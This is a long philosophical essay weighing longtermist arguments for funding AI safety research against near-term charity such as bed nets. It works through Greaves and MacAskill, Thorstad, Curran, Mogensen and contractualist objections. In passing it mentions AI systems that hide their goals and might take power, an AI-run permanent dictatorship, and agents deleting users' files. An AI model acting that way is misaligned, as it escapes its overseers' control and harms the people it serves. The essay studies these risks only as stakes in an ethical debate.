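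For the first step, Greaves and MacAskill start with humanity confined to Earth. If 10 billion people live in each century and we last a million years, as a typical mammal species might, there will be 100 trillion (10¹⁴) future lives. Settling the solar system or the galaxy would allow vastly more. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. They therefore think any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, but they also test the argument with two much lower figures.

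The second step needs an effect that does not fade. Extinction is permanent, and Greaves and MacAskill think that control of civilisation by a superintelligent AI could last as long as civilisation does. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, well below the 1–10% that experts tended to give. They then guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes:

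- The chance of catastrophe falls by 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.
- A billion dollars is 10 million lots of $100, so each $100 cuts the chance by 1 in a trillion.
- With 10¹⁴ future people, each $100 is worth as much as saving 100 lives.

For comparison, they use bed nets against malaria, which saved a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

| Estimate | What could justify it | Expected future people | Lives per $100 on AI safety | Compared with bed nets |
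|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times |
| Low | A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 40 million times |
| Main | Small chances of much larger futures | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times |

On the restricted estimate, the foundation's $10 million would do as much good as saving 10 million lives if spent on AI safety, and would save 2,500 lives if spent on bed nets. The legal-aid service would save far fewer than 2,500, so someone who rejects the longtermist argument and counts only lives should still decline to fund the service.

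No experiment supports the 1% figure, but it could be badly wrong without changing the ranking. On the restricted estimate, bed nets rank higher only if $1 billion cuts the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill describe one set of assumptions under which bed nets rank higher: 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that chance. They consider this combination unreasonable but admit the point is contentious.

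The funding figures are also out of date. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when the only major foundation focused on these problems spent under $30 million a year on them, and Coefficient's commitment to Resolution alone is now more than five times that. They say this neglect is crucial to their argument, and they are unsure whether the argument would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) explain in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism concerns the value of spending a little more on a small set of risks at present. The best use of later grants could therefore be different.

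The argument also assumes that a life matters equally whenever it is lived. Suppose we instead valued each year's lives 1% less than the previous year's. At 100 million lives a year, even an endless future would then count for as much as 10 billion present lives (100 million ÷ 0.01). A $100 gift to AI safety would be worth 0.01 lives, less than the same gift to bed nets. But the same discount would make one death today as bad as about 23,000 deaths in a thousand years, and almost no moral philosopher accepts that. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of specialists in which 38% favoured no such discount.

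### Tiny chances and unforeseeable effects

Suppose a donor can save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, but a donor who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. Greaves and MacAskill regard this problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

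The first of their two replies comes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a chain of gambles that starts with a guaranteed prize. Each gamble offers a much larger prize than the one before, with a slightly lower chance of winning it. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must at some step refuse to accept a tiny drop in probability, however much the prize grows, which also looks unreasonable.

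The second reply is that the chances are not so small. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls a driver fanatical for wearing a seat belt. On the estimate above, spending a billion dollars on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. The foundation's $10 million has a one-in-10-million chance, about the same as the risk of death on a 50-mile drive. People wear seat belts on those drives too, but that takes almost no effort, whereas the grant would take legal aid's whole budget. Partly for this reason, the argument may suit governments better than small donors. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly suggest that it may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

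We also cannot foresee most of the effects of our actions. A medieval longtermist might have tried to secure the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, without knowing that science mattered more. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the unforeseeable effects of an ordinary act, such as going shopping, are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when we compare options. Safety research differs because it has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to assume that it is no more likely to succeed than to make matters worse. That claim is open to challenge because some safety research may also speed up AI development. But no one can be sure that bed nets or legal aid will have better effects after 300 years than safety research, so our ignorance favours near-term spending only if the foundation ignores distant effects altogether.

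### Is the best option a duty?

People are not always obliged to do the most good. You may keep both kidneys, for example, even if donating one would do more good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that such freedoms shrink as the stakes grow. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. A donor who has already decided to give away $10 million makes a smaller sacrifice than either of these by choosing one charity over another, and the choice need not involve lying, stealing or killing. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the donor ought to choose an option that is close to best for the far future.

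Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, rejects the principle that high stakes override other moral considerations. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, grants future people the same kinds of complaint as living people but still finds them too weak, because each person gains so little from the spending. She objects to adding up many people's claims. Mogensen also raises the more basic objection that improving the far future may benefit no one in particular.

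### Why a safer future may not be better for the people in it

Suppose the foundation pays for research that leads to a safer AI policy, which makes the world of 2200 better. Amina lives in that world and has a well-being of 80. As with Parfit's energy policies, the choice also affects who is born. Without the safer policy, Amina would not have existed, and Ben would have lived instead, in a more dangerous world, with a well-being of 50.

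Without the policy, Amina would never have lived, so it did not raise her well-being from 50 to 80. The policy did not raise it from zero either, because zero describes a life with as much bad as good, and a person who never lives has no well-being at all. Similarly, if the foundation turns the research down, Ben can't say that the foundation should have made him better off, because if it had funded the research, someone else would have existed instead of him.

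This is a problem for anyone who shares the intuition, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. There are several ways to respond.

One response is to accept that we do nothing wrong by leaving distant people a worse world, as long as their lives are still worth living. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that shows a problem with this response. The policy would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now, but from two centuries onward, trillions of people would have much higher welfare than the different people who would exist without it. If only those whom a policy makes worse off can object, 8 billion people have a small complaint against the policy and nobody has a complaint against doing nothing. Greaves and MacAskill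 think any view with this result must be mistaken, since governments clearly ought to act on climate change.

Another response is that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone who would otherwise have existed. Parfit judged the two medical programmes in this way. He later defended a wider idea of benefit in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (Parfit, 2017). On this view, Amina benefits from having a good life even though it would not have been worse for her never to have lived. Her life gives her a larger benefit than Ben's would have given him, which counts in favour of the safer policy. Parfit also gave weight to how much each person receives, so a large benefit to one person would count for more than the same total spread thinly over a huge population.

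Another response, one of the main ones listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that the argument contains a mistake about probability. Before anyone chooses a policy, Amina has a minute chance of being born under either one. Suppose that chance is one in a trillion under each policy, and that whoever lives will have a well-being of 80 under the safer policy and 50 under the riskier one. Amina's prospects are then better under the safer policy, and so are Ben's. This is the ex ante view applied to people before their conception. Critics can reply that it gives prospects to countless people who will never exist, and it is hard to see why the foundation owes such people good prospects.

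#### Hiroko's children

Mogensen accepts that a happier future would be better but denies that we must bring it about. Southan's *Summary* of the paper explains Mogensen's example of a woman called Hiroko, who will be equally content whatever she does.

- If she can have either a mildly happy child or no child, she may have the child.
- If she can have either a gloriously happy child or no child, she may have no child.
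- If all three options are open, it seems that she may still have the mildly happy child, although the gloriously happy one would be better.

Mogensen explains this by distinguishing a moral reason's power to require an act from its power to justify one that would otherwise be wrong. You aren't required to save a stranger at great risk to your own life, but doing so would justify breaking an important promise. On this view, the reasons to create a gloriously happy life or to raise the well-being of people in the far future have strong power to justify but no power to require.

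For the foundation, this means that the far future might justify funding the deception team even if it had a duty to help people alive now. But the foundation would do nothing wrong by choosing legal aid. Southan adds that someone who declines to work for the future can't justifiably spend the time on video games instead. Working for the far future could have excused them from helping people now, but if they don't do that work, they still have the ordinary duty to help.

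The step from the first two choices to the third is open to doubt. In a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, two children will die in a collapsing building unless you save them. If you go in, you will lose your arms whether you save one or both. You may stay outside, and if only one child is there, you may go in to save that child. But if both are there, you may not go in and save only one. So a third choice can be wrong even when the two choices that seem to support it are permissible. Mogensen could answer that the second child has a complaint because they would be left to die, whereas the gloriously happy child Hiroko does not have never exists and so has no complaint.

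### Is anyone wronged by never being born?

If humanity dies out in 2100, the people who would have lived in 2200 will never exist. They will not live worse lives, and no one else will live in their place. In his best-known sentence, which Pummer quotes in *Adding Happy People*, the philosopher Jan Narveson expressed why this might not matter in itself: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

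Most people who feel neutral about creating happy people do not feel neutral about creating miserable ones. A couple who know that their child would live a short life of constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive, but knowing that a child would be happy does not seem to oblige anyone to conceive. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. A common defence is that a miserable child, once conceived, will exist and have a complaint, while a happy child who is never conceived has none. On this view, the billions of people killed in an extinction would be wronged, but nobody would be wronged by never being born.

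A comparison in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) tests this view. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Peace is better than the first war, and the first war is better than the second, but he asked which difference is greater. If we count only deaths in a population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills another 80 million, so the first difference is 99 times the second. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, while after the second there would be no more people. As Moreno points out, this reasoning supports putting the distant future first so far as the goodness of outcomes guides our choices.

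Someone who holds the asymmetry can resist Parfit's judgement by arguing that it may confuse how dreadful it would be to see humanity end with how bad it is that particular lives never begin. Defenders of Parfit have replies that do not depend on anyone being harmed.

The simplest argument is that a happy life is good, so a world with more happy lives is better even if no one would have missed them. On the restricted estimate, the loss from the second war then includes 100 trillion future lives as well as the last 80 million deaths. One difficulty is that the same principle gives every couple some reason to have another happy child. It also implies that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one in which everybody thrives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

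*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) collects other replies from the literature. Extinction would leave human projects unfinished and end every nation, culture and family, along with all art, science, music and philosophy. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler also argued that much of what we do now depends on people living after us. A cancer researcher would have far less reason to go to the laboratory if everyone were going to die a few years after her.

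These losses are serious, but most of them do not grow in proportion to the number of people who might have lived. The researcher's work does not become a billion times more pointless if 10²⁴ future people are lost rather than 10¹⁵. Someone who cares about culture and unfinished work therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction, even if they reject the claim that $100 for AI safety is worth a trillion lives.

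### People who would live under a bad regime

Greaves and MacAskill do not base their case on extinction, because they know that many people reject the view that adding lives is good. In most of their AI scenarios, the future population is large whether things go well or badly. In one, an authoritarian government is the first to build superintelligent AI. It uses AI police to crush every rebellion, and the leader hands power to an AI successor with the same goals, so no one can vote the regime out or wait for it to end.

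The people under such a regime would be real, and some of their complaints would be straightforward. Anyone already alive when it took power could complain that it had made their life worse. A child born centuries later into unbearable suffering could also complain, because under the asymmetry there are reasons not to create miserable lives.

The hard case is someone who is born under the regime in 2300 and has a life worth living, but is not allowed to speak freely, change jobs or leave. She has a complaint against her rulers, who could free her. It is less clear that she has one against us, because she is glad to be alive and would never have been born if we had prevented the regime.

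Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers a way to take her side. He argues that we have a requiring reason not to bring about lives insofar as they contain suffering, but only a permitting reason to bring about lives insofar as they contain happiness. Her suffering therefore counts against the choices that led to it, even though her life is worth living overall. A theory of rights could support a similar conclusion. If her rulers torture her, they violate her rights, and people who knowingly built the regime share the blame even if she would not have existed without it.

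Mogensen's argument is a weaker justification for ignoring the danger of a cruel and permanent regime, because it concerns raising average well-being further rather than preventing misery. So preventing such a regime has a stronger claim on the foundation's money than making a good future larger or happier. The deception team could help with both, if an AI system that hid its goals might one day take power. However, we know no more about how many people would suffer under the regime, or how badly, than about how likely it is to arise.

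### Rawls's limit on what the present owes

If future people have claims on us, adding up those claims could leave little for anyone alive now. Suppose each generation could turn $1 of its own spending into $3 for the next. A utilitarian would tell every generation to go without for the sake of later ones, unless the extra money did them much less good because they were richer.

Rawls tried to avoid this in *A Theory of Justice* with his just savings principle. He imagines people who must agree on how much each generation should save, without knowing which generation they belong to. Because they might live early or late, they would reject both extreme saving, which would burden early generations, and no saving, which would leave later ones with too little. The agreed rate would be low for poor societies and higher for richer ones. Once a society had secured just institutions, it could stop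 adding to its wealth and only maintain it.

Rawls had some trouble explaining why the people in his original position would save at all. He supposed that they all belonged to the same generation, so nothing they decided could change whether earlier generations had saved. In 1971 he assumed that they cared about their descendants. He later preferred to say that they would choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

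For Rawls, savings include more than money, because each generation must also pass on the gains of culture and keep its just institutions intact. A permanent AI dictatorship would destroy those institutions, so a generation that carelessly allowed one would have failed its successors. A generation that passed on working courts along with a large, avoidable risk of their collapse would not have fully done its duty either, even if by luck the collapse never happened.

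The principle is less useful for thinking about extinction. It covers what each generation should leave for the next, but does not clearly require that there be a next one. Rawls also gives no rate for reducing risks, as opposed to accumulating wealth. His later test can still help. We are glad that people in the 1960s spent money to prevent accidental nuclear war, but few of us would want them to have given up half their income to reduce the risk by a further one in a billion. By that test, people today owe serious precautions against AI catastrophe, but not every dollar that would increase the expected number of future lives.

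Under the rest of Rawls's theory, once a society has saved enough, its institutions should do as much as they can for the least advantaged, who may well include the man who lost his disability benefit. But Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and a private foundation need not have the same priorities. Barrett, in *Social Beneficence*, also challenges the assumption that justice takes priority over doing good. If he is right, a society that had fully met the savings principle could still have strong reason to spend more on the future.

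### Why a dangerous future can make safety worth less

Greaves and MacAskill multiply a small cut in this century's risk by the number of people who could live later. But those people would also have to survive the risks of their own centuries. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a model to show how much difference this makes. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v; that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r; and that extinction ends all value.

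Thorstad sums over an infinite series of centuries, but a shorter calculation gives the same answer. Let W be the expected value of the future as it looks today.

1. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces a future that is again worth W, because the risk never changes. So W = (1 − r)(v + W).
2. Solving this gives W = v(1 − r)/r. Surviving this century is therefore worth v + W = v/r.
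3. Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr.
4. The gain is fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the risk r. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is now worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. When the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century of human life.

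In Thorstad's model, a higher existential risk does not make cutting that risk by a given fraction more valuable, and it makes a grant that removes a fixed number of percentage points worth less. This undermines a common argument for safety work, in which people often quote risk estimates, such as philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, to show how much good prevention would do.

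Thorstad's result removes the trillions of lives from the argument, but it does not show that the foundation should reject the deception team, because a century of human life is still worth a great deal. If each century has 10 billion lives and AI is the only threat, at 0.1% a century, using Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion to remove 1% of that risk would be worth 100 million lives. That is 10 lives per $100, or 400 times better than bed nets. But if other dangers bring the total risk to 20% in every century, the same absolute cut of 1 in 100,000 is worth only 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100. That is only twice as many as bed nets save, and a factor of two means little when the inputs are guesses. If AI accounted for most of that 20% and the $1 billion removed 1% of the AI risk, safety spending would again be nearly 400 times better.

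#### Could later centuries be safer?

Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might make reducing risk astronomically valuable again. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth is worth 10v, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only 0.5v. If our actions cut the risk by a tenth in this century and every later one, the gain is five-ninths of v.

The change that works best is to suppose that we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall sharply. If humanity gets through, it can expect a very long future, so getting through is worth much more. Thorstad gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% when it starts at 20%:

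| Risk in each later, safer century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain from protecting humanity now is large only if the present danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 1-in-70,000 chance of surviving 50 centuries.

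The risk might fall if humanity grew wiser as well as more powerful, as the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord hoped. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that familiar improvements are too weak to lower the risk enough. For example, China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people either country cares about by less than seven, and the importance it attached to their survival by no more than that.

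Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument is that as people become richer, another purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has three doubts. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk, while most people worried about extinction blame technology. Safety technology can also create dangers, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one toward it. And countries may spend too little on safety even when they can afford it, because each would rather let the others pay.

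Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, which matters most to the deception team. A single AI-run authority might control every dangerous technology and keep the risk near zero for millions of years. Helping humanity reach that point safely could then be worth a great deal. But an authority that powerful could also be the permanent dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill fear, so its value would depend on whose goals it served.

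## Does AI safety research lose when claims are compared person by person?

Thorstad's model and the argument it challenges both add up small gains to a very large number of people. Many contractualists refuse to do that because they compare claims one person at a time. Curran argues that anyone who refuses to add up gains this way should usually turn down AI safety research, even if future people have claims as good as ours. She sets aside the non-identity problem, so solving it would not answer her argument.

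### Ten patients or 100 million people

In Curran's example, a philanthropist called Arthur can fund either treatment for ten patients or AI security research that would protect a country of 100 million people. The patients will all die without the treatment, and will almost certainly all live if they get it. Each person in the country has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe during their lifetime, and the research would halve that risk.

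- Without the research, the average number of deaths is 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100.
- With the research, it is 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50.
- The research therefore saves 50 lives on average, and the treatment saves ten.

Someone who adds up claims will fund the research. But each patient's chance of survival would rise from zero to nearly one, while each citizen's risk would fall by only 1 in 2 million, so a patient's claim is about two million times stronger than a citizen's.

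Curran concludes that Arthur must treat the patients on all four views that limit aggregation:

- Ex ante, with no aggregation: any patient has a far stronger claim than any citizen, so the patients come first.
- Ex ante, with partial aggregation: the citizens' claims could count together only if each were relevant to a patient's claim, and she thinks they are too weak.
- Ex post, with no aggregation: a catastrophe would kill everyone or not happen at all, so each possible victim's claim is again only 1 in 2 million as strong as a certain death.
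- Ex post, with partial aggregation: claims as weak as that are still irrelevant, so Arthur may not add them up.

In a companion chapter on contractualism, Curran draws the stronger conclusion that many long-term projects are impermissible rather than optional. Mogensen would let a donor choose either the far future or the present, but on Curran's argument, Arthur would wrong the patients by funding the research.

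The two verdicts reached without aggregating claims follow from the numbers. The other two depend on which claims are relevant, and judging that requires a test.

### When may a weaker claim count against a stronger one?

Curran takes her test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who starts with how far people may put themselves before others. You must put up with a sore throat to save a stranger's life, but you need not give up your own. People who compete for help are in a similar position, because one person's claim can deprive another of a rescue. If I would have a duty to bear my loss to spare you yours, I can't fairly press my claim against yours.

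Curran calls her version the Sacrifice Test. A claim to avoid a smaller harm is relevant to someone else's claim to avoid a larger one only if a person could permissibly refuse to suffer the smaller harm to prevent the larger. You may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, so a claim to avoid quadriplegia can count against a claim to avoid death. A claim to avoid being late for work can't, because you would be required to accept being late to save a life.

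To apply the test to risks, Curran imagines that Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is there to help. Harry can see no traffic, but visibility is poor, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him as he crosses. Most people think that Harry must cross. A tiny risk of death is therefore irrelevant to a child's probable death, and Curran thinks that a citizen's 1-in-2-million claim is irrelevant to a patient's for the same reason.

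She admits that some people have a different intuition when the example is more abstract, such as when Harry can save the child only by entering a lottery with a small chance of death. She gives more weight to what people think about everyday risks.

A critic could object that Harry risks only his own life. Suppose that he could save the child only by pressing a button that had a 1-in-2-million chance of killing 100 million people. Many of us would want him not to press it, although no one's risk would be greater than Harry's was in the original case. This example isn't decisive, because pressing the button would cause the deaths, whereas Arthur would only fail to prevent them. But it shows a limit of the Sacrifice Test. The test is applied to what each person would have to bear alone, so using it already assumes that the number of people at risk doesn't matter until each claim has passed.

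### Why it matters that everyone would die together

Curran's ex post verdicts would change if the citizens' risks were independent, like the risk of a rare illness. About 100 citizens would then die without the research and about 50 with it, so Arthur could be practically certain of saving more than ten people. If the patients asked why he had passed them over, he could truthfully say that dozens of others would otherwise have died.

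In the AI catastrophe Curran imagines, by contrast, Arthur's research has a 1-in-2-million chance of preventing 100 million deaths, and otherwise it will save nobody. It saves 50 people on average, but no possible outcome saves 50. Arthur would be almost sure that he had let ten people die without saving anyone, so he could not justify his choice to them by pointing to lives he expected to save. Curran thinks an average matters only as a guide to what we can expect to happen, so two projects with the same average can deserve different treatment.

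Moreno compares people on one ship, who will all die if it sinks, with people who each have a separate risk of dying from a disease. She thinks work on AI alignment is mostly like protecting the ship, because a misaligned superintelligent system would affect everybody at once.

Some frontier safety research is more like treating the disease. If research on deception also stopped AI agents from deleting their users' files, it would prevent many separate losses, and the foundation could reasonably expect to help somebody. But those losses are much smaller than death, so preventing them would add little to the case for funding the research over helping Arthur's patients.

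### How Curran answers two objections

The risk in Arthur's country is already tiny, while many people think the risk from AI is much higher. Curran replies that the claims are weak because Arthur can reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, not because the original risk is small. She thinks this is typical of attempts to influence the far future, which nobody can control with much certainty.

She allows two exceptions. Some projects, such as leaving money in trust, might affect the distant future with high probability. And if we expect future people to be very badly off, even a small improvement in their prospects might deserve extra weight.

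This reply is more convincing when applied to people born in a thousand years than to people alive now. Arthur's citizens are living people, whom Curran uses as a stand-in for distant generations. If AI could kill living people within a decade, a project might reduce their risk by much more than 1 in 2 million, and the difficulty of controlling what happens in the year 3000 would be irrelevant.

Another objection, which Curran credits to Kacper Kowalczyk, concerns the order of the calculation. She discounts each claim for its improbability and then asks whether it is relevant. If relevance were decided first, the citizens' claims would count as relevant, because death from AI is just as bad as death from illness. Discounting them afterwards would leave a total of 50 against the patients' 10, and Arthur should then fund the research.

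Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would save a great many passengers time but pass over a remote island where one person lives, with a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. If we judged relevance first, the passengers' convenience could never count against a death, and we would have to forbid the route however small the risk. She thinks a theory like that would be too cautious to use.

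The flight path example is a good reason to consider probability when judging relevance. But Curran accepts that her own order of calculation also has awkward results. It would probably rule out many present-day efforts to reduce natural disaster risk whenever they competed with treating a few dying patients. She suggests that there may be no consistent moral theory that both prevents many passengers' delays from outweighing the life of the man on the railway track and lets us protect ourselves against catastrophes.

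### Could the far future still have the strongest claim?

Moreno starts from a theory that forbids all aggregation, yet at first finds a reason to favour the far future. On this theory, a donor should look for the individual with the strongest claim, whenever that person lives. Moreno judges a claim's strength by how much the person would gain and how badly off they would otherwise be. Most people who will ever live may not have been born yet, so the person who could gain the most and the person with the worst life will probably both live in the future.

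Probability also counts against people in the distant future, because an attempt to help one of them will very likely fail, while a donor can be fairly sure that money for malaria prevention will help someone. Moreno suggests that the next few centuries may be a "sweet spot". More people will live in that period than are alive today, so some of them will probably have very strong claims, and we may still have a reasonable chance of helping them. She therefore favors a near- to medium-term focus, but would accept work on extinction risk if it had a high enough chance of success.

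Moreno doesn't say how high that chance must be, so her argument doesn't settle whether the deception team qualifies. But it does mean the team can make a better case by arguing that its research is likely to work soon than by appealing to trillions of future lives.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with any view that forbids or limits aggregation. Heikkinen uses two examples:

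- Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now, or set up a fund that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people.
- Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to extremely poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does basic research on AI. The cash would certainly help about a thousand households. The research has a very small chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people.

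A strong longtermist would choose the fund and the AI research if each does more expected good than the alternative. Someone who limits aggregation would save the life, because they hold that no number of minor ailments outweighs a death. They would also send the cash, at least on the ex ante view that Heikkinen prefers.

Preventing extinction raises both difficulties. Like Sarah's research, it has a small chance of success. Heikkinen also thinks that if coming into existence benefits people at all, it probably benefits them less than escaping extreme poverty would. Humanity's survival is then like Lisa's fund, since it would give a moderate benefit to each of a very large number of people.

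Greaves and MacAskill hold that ordinary moral limits give way when enough is at stake. Heikkinen replies that this principle is plausible only in certain cases. We should lie to a murderer to save ten people, but each of those ten has a stronger claim than the murderer. It is much less plausible that we should let someone die to prevent every broken fingernail in history, even if the broken nails add up to more harm than the death.

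Heikkinen concedes in a footnote that we can't always put one identified person ahead of any number of statistical lives, and so follows Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only one consideration among several. Sarah can then be right to send the cash even though the AI research has a higher expected value, but only if it isn't overwhelmingly higher. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate puts AI safety 4,000 times ahead of bed nets. If that figure is right, a view that also gives weight to total loss of life might imply that Sarah should fund the research after all. The disagreement would then depend on the size of the benefit, which comparing people one at a time was supposed to make less important.

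### Malaria nets and the contractualist donor

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for bed nets that protect people from mosquitoes. In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, Rethink Priorities gives a three-step argument that a contractualist should donate to AMF, or a charity like it, rather than to work on existential risk:

1. We should prevent a few people from certainly suffering grave harm rather than prevent tiny harms to many others.
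2. We should treat large and tiny risks of the same grave harm in the same way. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying in the next hour, while each of 200 others has a 1% chance. Protecting the 200 would save two lives on average, and protecting Amy would save half a life. The essay concludes that we should probably protect Amy.
3. Malaria charities cut some people's risk of death by much more than work on existential risk cuts anyone's.

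The third step looks easiest to defend for people who do not yet exist, because each possible person has only a tiny chance of being born. It is less secure for people alive now. The essay concedes that if AI is likely enough to kill them, and a donor can reduce that likelihood by enough, safety work "clearly beats global poverty work" even for a contractualist. The essay expresses doubt that most people would find both conditions met.

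The essay also allows that a small risk of a fate much worse than death could give someone a stronger claim than a larger risk of death would. For example, halving one person's 0.02% risk of 50 years of torture might matter more than halving another person's 20% risk of dying. A cruel AI regime could therefore give people stronger claims than extinction would, though the authors expect the relevant probabilities to be very low.

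#### Does the argument really support bed nets?

Several readers replied that contractualism wouldn't support AMF either. One imagined Mary, who will die of a rare disease unless somebody spends $1 billion on a cure. If 330 million Americans paid about $3 each, they could save her, and no one's loss of $3 compares with her death. At roughly $3 per bed net, the same money could buy hundreds of millions of nets and save tens or hundreds of thousands of people. But each recipient would gain only a small reduction in risk, so a strict contractualist would fund Mary's cure instead.

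Another reader described two missiles, only one of which we can shoot down. One will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and the other will certainly kill 1,000 city residents whom nobody can identify in advance. The ex ante view favours saving Bob, for the same reason it favoured saving Frick's trapped miner.

Bob Fischer, who wrote the essay with an anonymous colleague, accepted that such cases count against the ex ante view but did not think they refuted it. He replied that every moral theory has some terrible implications, so he prefers to consult several and look for actions that most of them support. He also suggested that a small risk of death may be relevant to a larger one, and that a contractualist could just rank the charities a donor is already considering. He wanted to persuade donors who take contractualism at all seriously not to give everything to reducing existential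 risk.

That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the conclusion much weaker than the essay's title. If a small risk of death can be relevant to a larger one, that helps the case for AI safety as well as the case for bed nets. Both cases then depend on how small a risk can be and still count.

### Can a 1-in-100 claim count against a certain death?

Suppose a donor can either save one patient from certain death or fund a research programme that would cut every living person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%. These figures are invented, but they change Arthur's problem considerably, because each person would gain a 1-in-100 reduction in their risk of death. That makes each claim 20,000 times stronger than a citizen's claim in Curran's example. With about 8 billion people alive, the programme would save 80 million lives on average.

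On the ex ante view without aggregation, the donor should save the patient, because one person's certain death is worse than anyone's 1% risk. On a strict version, the donor should save the patient even if the programme would cut everyone's risk from 99% to zero. Few people could accept that, so the strict view is a poor basis for rejecting safety research.

With partial aggregation, the answer depends on whether the claims are relevant. Suppose Harry has a 1-in-100 chance of dying if he crosses the road to save the child. We would admire him for trying, but it seems harsh to require it. If he may stay where he is, a 1-in-100 risk of death passes the Sacrifice Test against a certain death. Curran presents the test only as a necessary condition for relevance, so passing it does not prove that the claims are relevant. But if they are relevant, 101 people with such claims would outweigh one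 patient, and 8 billion would outweigh tens of millions.

Amy's case suggests the opposite. Her 50% risk is 50 times the 1% risk each of the others has, and Rethink Priorities thinks that gap is probably big enough for her to win. A certain death is 100 times a 1% risk. But the Sacrifice Test casts doubt on the verdict about Amy too, since it isn't obvious that any of the 200 would have to accept a 1% chance of death to protect her. The essay gives no rule for settling this.

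Curran could also appeal to correlated risk. The programme has a 99% chance of making no difference, so the donor can't reasonably expect to save anyone. But choosing the patient for that reason would mean saving one person and accepting an extra 1% chance that everybody dies. The same reasoning would rule out a flood barrier that protects a whole city but has only a 1% chance of ever being needed. At a 1% chance of success, the likelihood of saving nobody seems a weaker objection than it did when Arthur's chance was 1 in 2 million.

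The foundation's grant is much closer to Arthur's case. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $10 million for AI safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 10 million. A risk that small would not justify Harry in refusing to save a child. So if we judged the grant on its own against saving someone from certain death, Curran's argument would rule it out. Spending $1 billion would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100 only if the risk were far higher than Greaves and MacAskill assumed and the research far more effective. For example, the risk might be 10%, and the money might remove a tenth of it.

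### Should we judge donations or programmes?

A programme that cuts a risk by 1 in 100 could consist of 10,000 donations that each cut it by one in a million, if their effects add up. In this example, the risk is shared by a country of 100 million people, and each donor could instead treat ten patients like Arthur.

| | One donation | All 10,000 donations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each citizen's risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
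| Lives saved by research, on average | 100 | 1,000,000 |
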